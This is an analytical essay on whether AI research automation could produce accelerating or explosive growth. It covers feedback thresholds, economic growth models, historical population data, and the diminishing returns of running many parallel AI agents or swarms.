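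MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, base much of their case on this difference in growth rates. They put the growth of worldwide research effort below 5% a year and estimate that the total cognitive labor of AI systems, counting both better models and more copies, is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. They argue that once AI labor rivals human labor in quantity, the combined total must start to grow much faster. This part of the argument doesn't need r to be above one.

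Growth below the threshold stays fast only if someone keeps paying for more chips. If the developer in the example stopped adding them, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before.

The change at the threshold of r = 1 is also less abrupt than it sounds. The multiplier is 5 at r = 0.8 and 10 at r = 0.9, and it grows without limit as r approaches one. A developer with plenty of new chips and an r of 0.9 would see very rapid progress and might be unable to tell for years whether its r was 0.9 or 1.1.

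### Why the equation reaches infinity

If r = 2 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes a year, the twentieth takes about twelve hours. Doubling times keep shrinking by the same proportion, so infinitely many doublings take only 3.4 years in total, at which point efficiency is infinite. The same thing happens at any r above one, but later if r is close to one.

Reaching infinity in finite time is a feature of the equation, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working in the field expects it to happen. In the equation, each improvement enlarges the workforce the instant someone finds it. In reality, researchers have to test a change, often train a new model, and then start using it. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time. He proves that a quantity can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks toward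 zero fast enough. Otherwise, only finitely many rounds fit in that time, and each adds a finite amount.

Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers, like Yudkowsky's chip engineers, run on the computers they improve. If they need two years to double the computers' speed, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so in the model the speed becomes infinite after four years. But making a new generation of chips takes some minimum time, no matter how fast the designers think.

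With such a minimum, efficiency in the r = 2 example no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. If each round of research doubles software efficiency and no round can take less than a month, the rounds get shorter for a little over three years, until they take one month each. After that, efficiency doubles every month, which is steady exponential growth of more than 4,000-fold a year.

That could not last either, because any given piece of thinking must require some minimum amount of computation. Ord considers it plausible that progress would begin at the exponential pace of human research, speed up while automation shortens the loop, continue at a faster exponential pace once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off near a ceiling.

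Early measurements could not show which path progress was on. An AI system's abilities could grow 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and Ord points out that this pattern could continue forever without reaching infinity. Many people would nevertheless take those three months as a sign of approaching it. An r above one is best read as meaning that each doubling currently takes less time than the last.

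The equation also lacks a separate term for smarter minds. It counts copies and their efficiency, so Ord describes it as a model of a labor explosion more than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Yudkowsky would presumably say that this increase in intelligence is the important part.

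### Software, chip design and chip production

Research can supply more research labor through hardware as well as software. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops: AI can improve its own software, design better chips, and, together with robots, build more chips.

The software loop is the fastest. A change that lets an existing model run on fewer operations can reach every copy almost at once. Ord notes that some software loops take only seconds, such as an agent rewriting the program that gives it instructions and tools, but he expects these loops to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Designing a better way to train models takes months. Forethought adds that training each new generation could also take months, although developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run.

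Improvements in chip design take longer to help research, because a factory must first make the chips and workers must install them. Small changes to a design can help within a year or two. A new manufacturing method takes far longer. Ord says it would take decades to develop a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's chips.

The production loop is the slowest, at least while people build the factories, because a new chip factory takes years to construct. At present, copies earn revenue from customers, the developer spends it on chips, and the chips run more copies. Davidson and colleagues are interested in a later stage, when robots can build the factories. Twice as many robots could build twice as many factories and robots, so output would keep pace with input even without new ideas. Any improvement in the robots would then push r above one.

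The loops reinforce one another. Research labor grows at the sum of the growth rates of software efficiency, chip performance and the number of chips. If software research has an r of 0.5 and chip research has an r of 0.6, neither can sustain an acceleration alone, but together they can, because their r values sum to 1.1. Davidson and colleagues therefore add the r values of all the loops that are running.

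They guess that the software loop alone has about a 50% chance of sustaining an acceleration, the chip design loop about 65% and the production loop about 80%. For software and chip design together the figure is 75%, and for all three it is 90%. These figures come from what they call a rough research note, and assume that regulation and other human obstacles don't interfere. If their ranking is right, the software loop, which could transform AI within months, is the least likely of the three to sustain an acceleration, and production, the slowest loop, is the most likely.

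*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the loops in a model of the whole economy, in which research in one sector helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors is enough to reach the equation's infinite point within six years. The result shows that the software loop might need little help from the rest of the economy, though the infinite point is, as before, not a forecast.

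### A simulation of the software loop

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated how far the potentially fastest loop would go by itself. They held the stock of chips fixed and supposed that a developer had just automated all its AI research. In this scenario, the developer has 30 equally capable AI systems for each human researcher, and each system thinks 30 times as fast as a human, which gives the developer 900 times as much research labor.

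Davidson and Houlden assumed that 900 times the labor would bring less than 900 times the progress, because copies duplicate each other's work and have to share the same computing power for experiments, which the simulation holds constant. In a simple economic calculation they used as one guide, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up software progress 2.8-fold, and having them think 30 times as fast speeds it up 5.5-fold. Speed helps more because a fast researcher can build on its own results, while parallel ones may find the same thing twice. Together the two effects give a factor of 15. After considering other evidence, including a survey of five AI researchers, they let the initial speed-up range from 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

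For r, they used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. They measured software in units of copies, so an improvement that makes models smarter counts as a doubling if it helps research as much as doubling the number of copies would. They acknowledge that this conversion is speculative.

To keep growth from becoming infinite, Davidson and Houlden set a ceiling on software improvement and had r fall by the same amount with each doubling, reaching zero at the ceiling. They based the ceiling on human learning. A person's lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10²⁴ operations, and they supposed that training an AI able to automate research might take 10²⁸. They then guessed how much a learning system could improve on the human brain with better data and fewer biological constraints. In total, they allowed for efficiency gains of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress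 at recent rates. They consider this part of the model especially uncertain.

They then ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges. In about 60% of runs, software alone produced at least three years' worth of AI progress within one year, and in about 20% it produced at least ten. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, from chips and software combined. They attribute half of that pace to software, so three years of AI progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress. They think thirty years of progress could not happen in one year without a radically new approach to AI.

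Most of the speed in these results comes from the large initial jump in research labor rather than from the feedback. With the median values, the first doubling of software takes about 11 days, and each later one is only about 3% shorter. The acceleration ends a sixth of the way to the ceiling, counted in doublings, when r has fallen from 1.2 to 1.

A quick calculation with the same ranges supports this. If software progress kept its initial speed for a year, three years of progress would need an initial speed-up of at least 6, and ten years would need at least 20. The chances of drawing such values from the range are 60% and 17%, almost exactly the same as in the full simulation. Over a whole year, the runs in which the loop slows down or meets the ceiling roughly balance those in which it speeds up.

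Two variants of the model give similar results for three years of progress in one. In the first, developers must train new models from scratch and spend some of their efficiency gains on faster training, which barely changes the results. In the second, AI gradually takes over research across five years, and the chance of ten years of progress in one rises from about 18% to 32%. Davidson and Houlden attribute this rise to the more optimistic values of r and the more distant ceiling they used for an earlier starting point.

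The effect of the feedback is much clearer over shorter periods. At a constant speed, the chance of fitting three years of progress into four months would be about 21%, and fitting in ten years would be impossible because it would need a speed-up of 60. In the simulation, the chances are 41% for three years and 12% for ten.

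## Whether ordinary firms and past economies have the same feedback

In that simulation, a developer's discoveries give it more researchers without it having to recruit anyone or buy chips. The fourth premise of the argument from copying is that ordinary firms and economies have no comparably quick way to turn discoveries into researchers. They do have slower ways, some of which closely resemble this loop.

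### What a firm can do with a discovery

A drug company whose chemists invent a better method of screening molecules can sell the drugs it finds and spend the profit on research, either by hiring more chemists or by buying better equipment. This is an example of what Davidson and colleagues call the economic feedback loop. The method also helps the present chemists get more done. But however well it works, it doesn't produce new chemists, so the company has to find people whom someone else has raised and trained.

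A single company can add staff very quickly. In 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770, according to The Information. Their combined staff grew 2.3-fold in less than a year. Over a longer period, *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* reports that staff grew 2.4-fold a year at Anthropic, twofold at OpenAI and 1.4-fold at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff again in 2026, to 8,000, but Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) links this to a push to sell to businesses, so many of the recruits may not be researchers.

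Epoch AI found that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. That is faster than its staff is growing, but the gap is too small for the growth rate alone to distinguish copying AI researchers from rapid hiring. The bigger difference is where the labor comes from. When Anthropic hires an engineer, another employer usually loses one. *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) reports that the United States had 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. That is growth of between 5% and 6% a year, over a period in which OpenAI's staff grew about tenfold.

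Hiring from a shared pool of researchers also gets more expensive. Suppose a laboratory pays 100 researchers $1 million each and has to offer $1.2 million to attract 20 more. If it raises everyone's pay to match, its payroll goes from $100 million to $144 million, so each recruit adds $2.2 million. Competitors can then raise their own salaries and hire back some of the recruits.

Chips also come from a shared pool, and a developer's supply can't grow faster than the world's for long. But the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. A developer that kept its share could have run three times as many copies by the end of the year, while a firm that kept its share of American programmers would have had about 5% more programmers.

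Universities come closer than companies to having a feedback loop that produces researchers. A professor can train dozens of doctoral students, some of whom become professors and train dozens more. But a discovery in chemistry doesn't shorten the time it takes to train each student.

### Tools that improve tools

Computing offers better counterexamples, because its products are often used to make their own successors. Engineers design chips with software that runs on earlier chips, and nobody could arrange billions of transistors by hand. Each new generation of chips runs the design software faster but doesn't add any engineers, and the industry had to keep recruiting them. The engineers of the 2010s had vastly better computers than those of the early 1970s, but the growing difficulty that Bloom and colleagues measured outweighed whatever those computers contributed.

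A compiler that compiles itself is a more direct example of feedback, but the gains stop almost at once. The build process for GCC, a widely used free compiler, normally compiles it three times. An existing compiler first translates GCC's new source code into a working program. That program translates the same source code, and the result may run faster because it benefits from any new optimizations. This second version then translates the source code once more, and the build process checks that the second and third versions match. A difference means something has gone wrong. A real compiler doesn't get a little faster with every pass, as Yudkowsky's imaginary one did. It has a fixed list of optimizations, and once it has applied them to itself, it has nothing more to gain until programmers think of new ones.

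Better programming languages, code libraries and AI assistants help everyone who writes software, including the people who make programming tools. If a new tool doubles the output of 100 programmers, they get as much done as 200 did before. An economist could reasonably ask why it matters whether the extra output comes from more people or more productive ones. The research equation in the previous section works the same way if R stands for effective labor. The condition for acceleration adds up the strengths of all the feedbacks, through both tools and people.

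That equation already accounts for tools. Better instruments lower β and the exhaustion of easy discoveries raises it, so estimates of β from past research include the help that researchers got from microscopes, compilers and faster chips. A positive β means that this help did not make up for the growing difficulty of discovery. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Michael Kremer, 1993) used a version of the equation with the whole population in place of research labor.

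If β were negative, better technology would make growth accelerate even with a constant population, and the acceleration would itself get faster. Kremer rejects this because of how modern growth has behaved. The growth rate of income per person rose from 0.5% a year at the start of the nineteenth century to 2% at its end, but it did not rise by more than another 1.5 percentage points over the twentieth. So far, better technology alone has not been enough to cause runaway growth, at least in the economy as a whole.

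Tools also differ from workers in practice because a tool usually does only part of a job. If software does half of a researcher's work instantly, the researcher still has to do the other half, so output can at most double. If it does 90%, output can rise tenfold, and if it does 99%, a hundredfold, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few percent. Another researcher, or a copy that can do the whole job, helps with every part of it. A tool therefore becomes labor when no part of the job still needs a person.

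People called "computers" once did calculations for a living. Machines took over that job completely, and the supply of calculation has since grown enormously. Research output has grown far less, because research needed things other than calculation.

### Kremer's model of people and ideas

For most of history, whole economies may have had a feedback from ideas to people. In Kremer's model, a larger population has more ideas, because each person has some chance of inventing something and an invention costs the same however many people use it. The model also uses an idea from the English economist Thomas Malthus. When technology improves, people are better fed and have more surviving children, and the population grows until income per person falls back to its old level.

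With a fixed amount of land, Kremer writes income per person as A ÷ p^(1−α), where p is population and 1 − α is the share of income that goes to land. If that share is one third, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people. In the simplest version of the model, λ is one and β is zero. With g for the research productivity of each person, this gives:

growth rate of technology = g × p

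growth rate of population = g × p ÷ (1 − α)

A population twice as large therefore grows twice as fast, which is much faster than exponential growth.

Kremer compared this with estimates of world population over the past million years. By his figures, population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037% a year from then until AD 1, and 0.073% a year from AD 1 to 1600. In the 1960s it grew by 2% a year. Across 37 periods, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. Population size explained 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when he gave long periods more weight.

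Kremer also used a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off several parts of the world from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the regions with the most land, and so presumably the most people, should have made the most progress by the time Columbus restored contact. The ranking fit this prediction. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities and farms, and then by mainland Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmania came fourth, without the boomerang, the spear-thrower or bone tools. Flinders Island, the smallest region, came last, and its inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer put the probability of this order arising by chance at 1 in 120. But five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

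In the model, the acceleration eventually ends itself. People can have only so many children, so once technology improves fast enough, population can't keep up and income per person starts to rise. Above a certain income, people choose to have fewer children, and new ideas then make people richer without adding many people. Kremer mentions a 1960 paper in which three electrical engineers left out this step. They extended the trend and concluded, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. That date has passed, and world population is a little over 8 billion.

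### Doubts about the population data

Kremer took most of his figures from an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, calls most of its numbers for the years before 1500 little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones gave figures for Germany while admitting that they had almost no data until the late Middle Ages. For 35% of countries, they assumed the same population growth between the years 1 and 1000. They also preferred a lower world total for AD 1 partly because it fitted better on an exponentially rising curve. Researchers can hardly use such figures to find out what shape the curve has. (Kremer had considered this problem, and argued that exponential guesswork would count against his theory, which predicts something faster than an exponential.)

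In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He found very little evidence that growth had been accelerating for thousands of years. He thinks a single jump around the Industrial Revolution fits at least as well, and that Kremer's model probably exaggerates how much innovation drove early population growth.

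Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments that the data between AD 1 and 1500 are too poor to use, since a 50% error in the population of AD 1 would be enough to change the result. But he thought this removed only one piece of evidence among several. Growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, when the data get better, and he considered steady acceleration with random disturbances a simpler theory than a series of separate jumps. David Roodman, who built his own statistical model of long-run growth, objected in a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that Garfinkel was testing too narrow a claim. Roodman argued that any increase in the growth rate as the economy doubles leads to infinity if it continues, so the rate need not double each time, as it does in Kremer's simple model. He estimated that a doubling of world output has raised its growth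 rate by a little under 50%, but accepted that growth may have sped up in bursts.

*A note on historical economic growth* takes this debate into account and still considers the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit. The fall in birth rates is much better documented than the acceleration before it. People in rich countries have fewer children than people in poor ones, so any feedback that once ran from ideas to population has stopped in rich countries.

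### A new feedback or an old one

If Kremer is even roughly right, discoveries in past economies enlarged the workforce that made further discoveries. Erdil and Besiroglu write that AI labor would restore increasing returns to scale. Higher output led to more workers in the farming economies of Kremer's model, but in a modern economy it leads to more machines and higher incomes while the population hardly responds, so labor limits growth. AI workers would remove that limit because investors could pay for more of them, as they now pay for more machines.

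Erdil and Besiroglu take the returns to research for the American economy as a whole to be about 0.32, far below one. Even with returns this low, they show that growth accelerates if output also pays for machines and AI workers, as long as doubling the number of both raises output by more than about 60% with unchanged technology. A growing food supply similarly helped the older feedback between population and ideas.

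The obvious change is that the supply of researchers can grow much faster. World population doubled in about 950 years at its average rate from AD 1 to 1600, and in 35 years at its fastest. If the stock of chips triples every year, the number of AI researchers it can run doubles in less than eight months, even without better software. Few people in Kremer's economy invented anything, and each new person needed many years of food and care before having a chance to, while a copy of an AI researcher can start work the same day.

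Copying would also let a single company have this feedback to itself for as long as it could keep its methods secret. Kremer points out that Belgium is rich although few Belgians have ever lived, because it can use inventions from everywhere. Farming methods and iron tools also spread between kingdoms, so the feedback he describes operated across the whole world, or across a continent cut off from the rest. A developer that finds a cheaper way to run its models can keep the method secret and use all of the extra copies itself.

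The fall in birth rates also has no obvious counterpart among AI researchers. Parents may prefer smaller families as they get richer, but a developer has no similar reason to want fewer copies. It does face something like the limit on how fast people can have children, since even a software improvement takes time to test and put into use.

### Soares and Christiano on thresholds

A discussion in June 2022 was about whether recursive self-improvement is a separate event at all. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Bensinger and Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered critics who thought MIRI had given the idea too much attention. They described the idea as mainly a reply to people who doubted AI could rise far above human ability, or who expected growth to continue as usual. They admitted that the best guess of MIRI co-founder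 Yudkowsky had once been a "seed AI", a small, well-understood program that would take over the work of improving itself. But the success of deep learning, which produces large, opaque models, had made a seed AI less likely to come first, they said, and an AI might now do extraordinary things before it improved itself much. A commenter objected that the idea had been more than a debating point, because MIRI had originally intended to build a seed AI.

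Christiano replied that this still missed the disagreement. He saw improving AI as one of many kinds of work people do, and he expected AI to surpass people at it at roughly the same time as at other work. His rough guess was that AI would surpass people at 15% to 60% of tasks before it surpassed them at AI research. AI would take over some parts of that research while people still added value in others. He therefore expected progress to speed up continuously, over years rather than decades, and companies to keep learning from one another's methods.

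Christiano contrasted this with a view he attributed to Yudkowsky and Soares, in which AI progress resembles a nuclear chain reaction. In a reactor, k is the number of further fissions that each fission causes, and the reaction sustains its own growth once k is above one. In this picture, early AI systems would improve parts of their own design and then run out of improvements. A single innovation might then push k above one, and progress would accelerate without people, starting from a world much like today's. Christiano thought k would already be above one well before any dramatic takeoff, while progress was still comparatively slow. He also made a testable prediction that by the time AI had doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, and most likely about a trillion.

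Soares answered that self-improvement was not the main source of his disagreement. He expected AI to cross some threshold like the one that humans crossed and chimpanzees did not, and self-improvement might or might not be involved. He guessed that he or Yudkowsky had sometimes confused this kind of threshold with the one for self-improvement. Another reply on his side was that many things in science sometimes fall into place suddenly, and that an AI able to do one science would soon be able to do them all.

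Christiano's description has held up better as an account of how AI came to do research. The systems that do research are large models from big companies, and they write code with the same languages and tools as people. But gradual automation can still produce a fairly sudden change, because the last few percent of a researcher's work matter a great deal. If AI takes over those tasks over ten years, research will accelerate steadily, but if it does so within six months, the change will feel like a threshold to everyone involved.

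The mathematical threshold can't settle the dispute either. Crossing it changes little at first, which fits Christiano's view, but makes an enormous difference in the long run.

### Three tests of a difference in kind

People who call AI self-improvement different in kind can mean at least three things, and whether they are right may depend on which one they mean.

They may mean that the scarce input becomes reproducible, so that people can make more of it with the output it helped to create. Machines have long been reproducible in this sense, unlike trained researchers. Workers in general were reproducible in Kremer's farming economy, where land was the fixed input. Copying would make research labor reproducible if AI systems can do the whole job of a researcher, even if progress never accelerated. But it might only move the scarcity elsewhere, as happened when machines took over arithmetic,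 and then the question would be whether the new scarce input is reproducible.

Feedback can also mean that growth can cross a threshold and then keep accelerating without further outside help. If β is positive, better tools can't make this happen for a research team of constant size. Kremer's population could in theory grow this way until birth rates fell. For copies on a fixed stock of chips, it depends on whether r is above one, so fully reproducible labor isn't enough by itself.

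Finally, the cycle may be too short for everyone outside it to adjust. Kremer's loop may have accelerated for thousands of years, but each turn took at least a generation, so laws, cities and rival states had time to change. This test depends as much on how fast outsiders adjust as on how fast the loop runs. If competitors need a year or so to catch up, as Hanson expected, and software efficiency doubles every seven or eight months, they could respond after one or two doublings. But in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, with median values, the first doubling takes about 11 days.

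## What each additional copy contributes

A developer whose discoveries let it keep adding copies may still get much less extra research than it hopes for. A factory with twice the workers, machines and land can make the same things twice. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling the inputs to research doesn't guarantee twice the output. If two teams discover the same algorithm, the second description of it is worth almost nothing. This gives a reason to doubt the fifth premise of the argument from copying, that additional copies add to what the others find.

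The research equation deals with this through the duplication penalty λ. A workforce n times as large makes n^λ times as much progress, so at λ = 0.5 a hundredfold workforce gives ten times the progress:

| Size of workforce | Progress at λ = 0.5 | Progress at λ = 0.7 | Progress at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 10 times | 25 times | 100 times |
| 10,000 times | 100 times | 630 times | 10,000 times |
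| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | 16,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

The next copy adds even less than the average one. With 100 researchers and λ = 0.5, the average researcher contributes a tenth of what a lone researcher would achieve, but the 101st adds only about a twentieth.

A single exponent combines the effects of several different problems: researchers repeat each other's work, some steps can't begin until others end, large groups take effort to organize, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

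### Repeated work, waiting and coordination

Suppose 100 ideas look equally promising and each researcher picks one at random, without knowing what the others have picked. Ten researchers will probably try nine or ten different ideas, 100 will try about 63, and 1,000 will almost certainly try all 100, with 900 repeats. A shared list would prevent the repeats, and copies can keep one more easily than people can, because they can read each other's logs very quickly. But there are still only 100 ideas, so 900 of the 1,000 researchers would have nothing useful to do until the results lead to new ones.

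Waiting for results is harder to avoid. Trammell imagines a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. However many of today's engineers join the team, they won't manage it in the next ten minutes, since they have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. A formula from a 1967 paper by the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, which *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* applies to AI agents, gives the limit. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence, n copies can finish it at most this many times as fast as one:

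1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

When 5% of the work is sequential, 100 copies are about 17 times as fast as one, and a million are just under 20 times as fast.

*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) models a search for a better way to train an AI model as a network of steps. Each step varies or combines earlier ones and can't start until they finish. Chai fitted the shape of the network to two real automated searches for training methods, one for language models and one for image generators. A typical network has 723 steps in 17 layers, and a step in the deepest layer takes ten times as long as one in the first. On those figures, one agent would need roughly 3,000 units of time to complete the whole network, while a chain of steps from top to bottom takes about 94. So no number of agents could finish the search much more than 30 times as fast as one agent. Stopping early would usually miss the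 best result, which lay 94% of the way down the network in the language model search.

Coordination also becomes harder as a team grows. A team of 100 contains 4,950 pairs of members who might need to exchange information, while ten separate teams of ten contain 450. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 12 long tasks to 100 agents, all running a fairly small model. The tasks included speeding up code for AI chips, proving theorems and exploiting security flaws. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted. On 10 of the 12 tasks, ten teams of ten beat 100 agents working alone. The ten teams also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where it was tried. Members of a small team can build on each other's work, and because the teams don't communicate, a bad choice by one doesn't mislead the others.

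Ord has estimated the overall penalty for swarms, which are groups of agents that work on a problem together. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that Ord finds using ten times as many agents is worth only as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens. That puts λ at about 0.5 to 0.7. In one case, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to perform equally well. Each of the four therefore wrote half as many tokens as the single agent, so they could finish in half the time. Ord had hoped for a lower λ, which would make an intelligence explosion less likely.

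The economic calculation that guided Davidson and Houlden implies a λ of only 0.3, since 30 times as many researchers made progress 2.8 times as fast. But in that calculation the researchers shared a fixed amount of computing power for experiments. Ord's estimate leaves out this constraint, so it may be too generous for AI research.

### Quantity against quality

Tadepalli objects to a different feature of the equation: it measures research labor in a single unit, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

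The objection is strongest when progress depends on one difficult idea. If each student has a 1 in 1,000 chance of thinking of it, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 students will, although someone still has to notice which student is right. But if the idea is beyond all of them, adding more students doesn't help.

Developers can reply that they don't have to copy the student. If they ever have one AI system as good as Radford, they can run thousands of copies of it. But until then, adding copies of today's best system won't necessarily produce ideas that a single copy can't.

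A developer could also keep the same model and let each copy think for longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured how much this helps. AISI's *More compute, more capability* separates serial from parallel use of compute. In serial use, one agent keeps working on a problem, which lets it explore and correct its mistakes. In parallel use, several agents make shorter attempts, and having more attempts raises the chance that one succeeds.

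AISI gave models increasingly large token budgets and recorded which tasks they could solve. It estimated that the best models, given 2.5 million tokens, had an 80% success rate on narrow cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens increased that task length to 14 hours. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens. Twelve copies with 2.5 million tokens each would have had the same total, but if each started from the beginning, they would presumably all have run out of tokens before finishing.

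So a copy's weights don't completely determine its ability. But using twenty times as many tokens increased task length only sevenfold, and longer runs don't help on every task. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found the largest gains where agents can check their own work, for instance by running code. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving, but after some point each further tenfold increase helped less. A developer can use that point to decide when to stop lengthening runs and start new ones.

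### Longer runs against more runs

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares one long run with ten runs that each get a tenth of the tokens, counting the ten as a success if any one of them succeeds. The ten shorter runs did better on all five sets of tasks. The success rate rose from 62.5% to 65.3% on difficult mathematics and from 67.3% to 70.1% on difficult software problems. The gains were much bigger on expert-level academic questions, from 41.7% to 60.6%, and on health questions, where the average score rose from 50.1% to 78.4%.

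These scores assume a way to pick out the best of the ten answers. Tests can often do that for software, but it is much harder for health questions, where the gain was largest, so a developer might be unable to use most of that gain. The same problem arises in research whenever checking a result takes nearly as much work as producing it.

The futurist Ramez Naam reviews experiments with parallel agents in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026). He concludes that more agents solve many problems faster but add much less ability to solve harder ones, where the gains often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. The measured gains at 100 agents are far smaller than models of an intelligence explosion assume, and the gap grows to orders of magnitude when he extends the curves to a billion agents. That is an enormous extrapolation, and Naam says that there is less experimental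 data than he would like and that the returns may change.

Naam's conclusion can be consistent with Ord's λ of 0.5 to 0.7 because the two use different measures. Ord asks how many tokens a single agent would need to match a swarm, while Naam asks how much harder a problem the swarm can solve. By Ord's estimate, 100 agents match one agent given 10 to 25 times as many tokens as each of them uses. If extra tokens help as much as they did in AISI's cybersecurity tests, the swarm could handle tasks only about four to eight times as long as one of its agents could handle alone.

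The right measure for AI research depends on where progress comes from. If it comes mainly from thousands of moderate improvements that today's models can already find, working through them faster is nearly as good as being smarter. If it depends on rare ideas that today's models can't come up with, Naam's doubts are much more serious.

### The Navier–Stokes swarm

In September 2026, a very large swarm solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

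OpenAI ran the agents on an unreleased model much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its leading public model at the time. It divided them into groups whose members could send each other messages, read a stored copy of the internet and run code. The groups worked on all the open Millennium problems and a few others, and different groups got different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that smooth flows never break down and others tried to prove that they can.

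Nearly 100 agents then took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction. This surprised OpenAI's staff, who decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution, and switched to a further trained version of the model when it became available. After the groups had tried different approaches, the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. With this guidance, one group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to translate it into the proof-checking language Lean and verify it.

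The work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. At the rate measured on METR's software tasks, that many tokens would replace between 65 and 650 years of one person's work.

The swarm did more than produce 10,000 separate attempts, since agents exchanged messages and built on earlier results. But people did an important part of the coordination by choosing the problems, assigning the versions, moving the agents and deciding when to combine what the groups had learned. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also describes OpenAI's mathematicians as directing the agents.

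OpenAI reports no attempt at Navier–Stokes by a smaller group with the same model and the same Euler solution, so we can't tell from its account how much it mattered that there were 10,000 agents and not 100. At λ = 0.5, 10,000 agents working for 88 hours would match one agent working for about a year, and at λ = 0.7, one agent working for about six years. On that reading, the main benefit of the swarm was speed, as Naam would expect. But the calculation assumes that a single agent could work productively on one problem for years, which nobody has shown.

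The result is evidence against any claim that swarms are useless on the hardest problems. It is weaker evidence on whether copies of an older model would have succeeded, which Naam doubts. Mathematics also suits swarms unusually well because a computer can check a finished proof, whereas an agent with a new idea for training AI models usually has to run an experiment to test it.

### Errors that copies share

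Copies of a model have the same weights, so they tend to overlook the same things, whereas different human researchers often make different mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Statistics gives an idea of how costly this can be. Suppose that n copies each estimate how promising a research direction is, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Averaging their estimates is then only as accurate as averaging this many independent ones:

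n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of just 0.1, 100 copies are worth about nine independent researchers, and a million are worth ten.

Epoch AI found weaknesses shared by several models when it gave them its own regular work, such as planning research projects, and graded it by the standard for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported an average of 65% for the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covered six models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but no model fully met the standard on any task. On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

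They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This is a particular problem for a team of copies, because a reviewer with the same weights as the author will probably have the same preference. And if every copy settles for its first idea, running a thousand of them will produce far fewer than a thousand different ideas.

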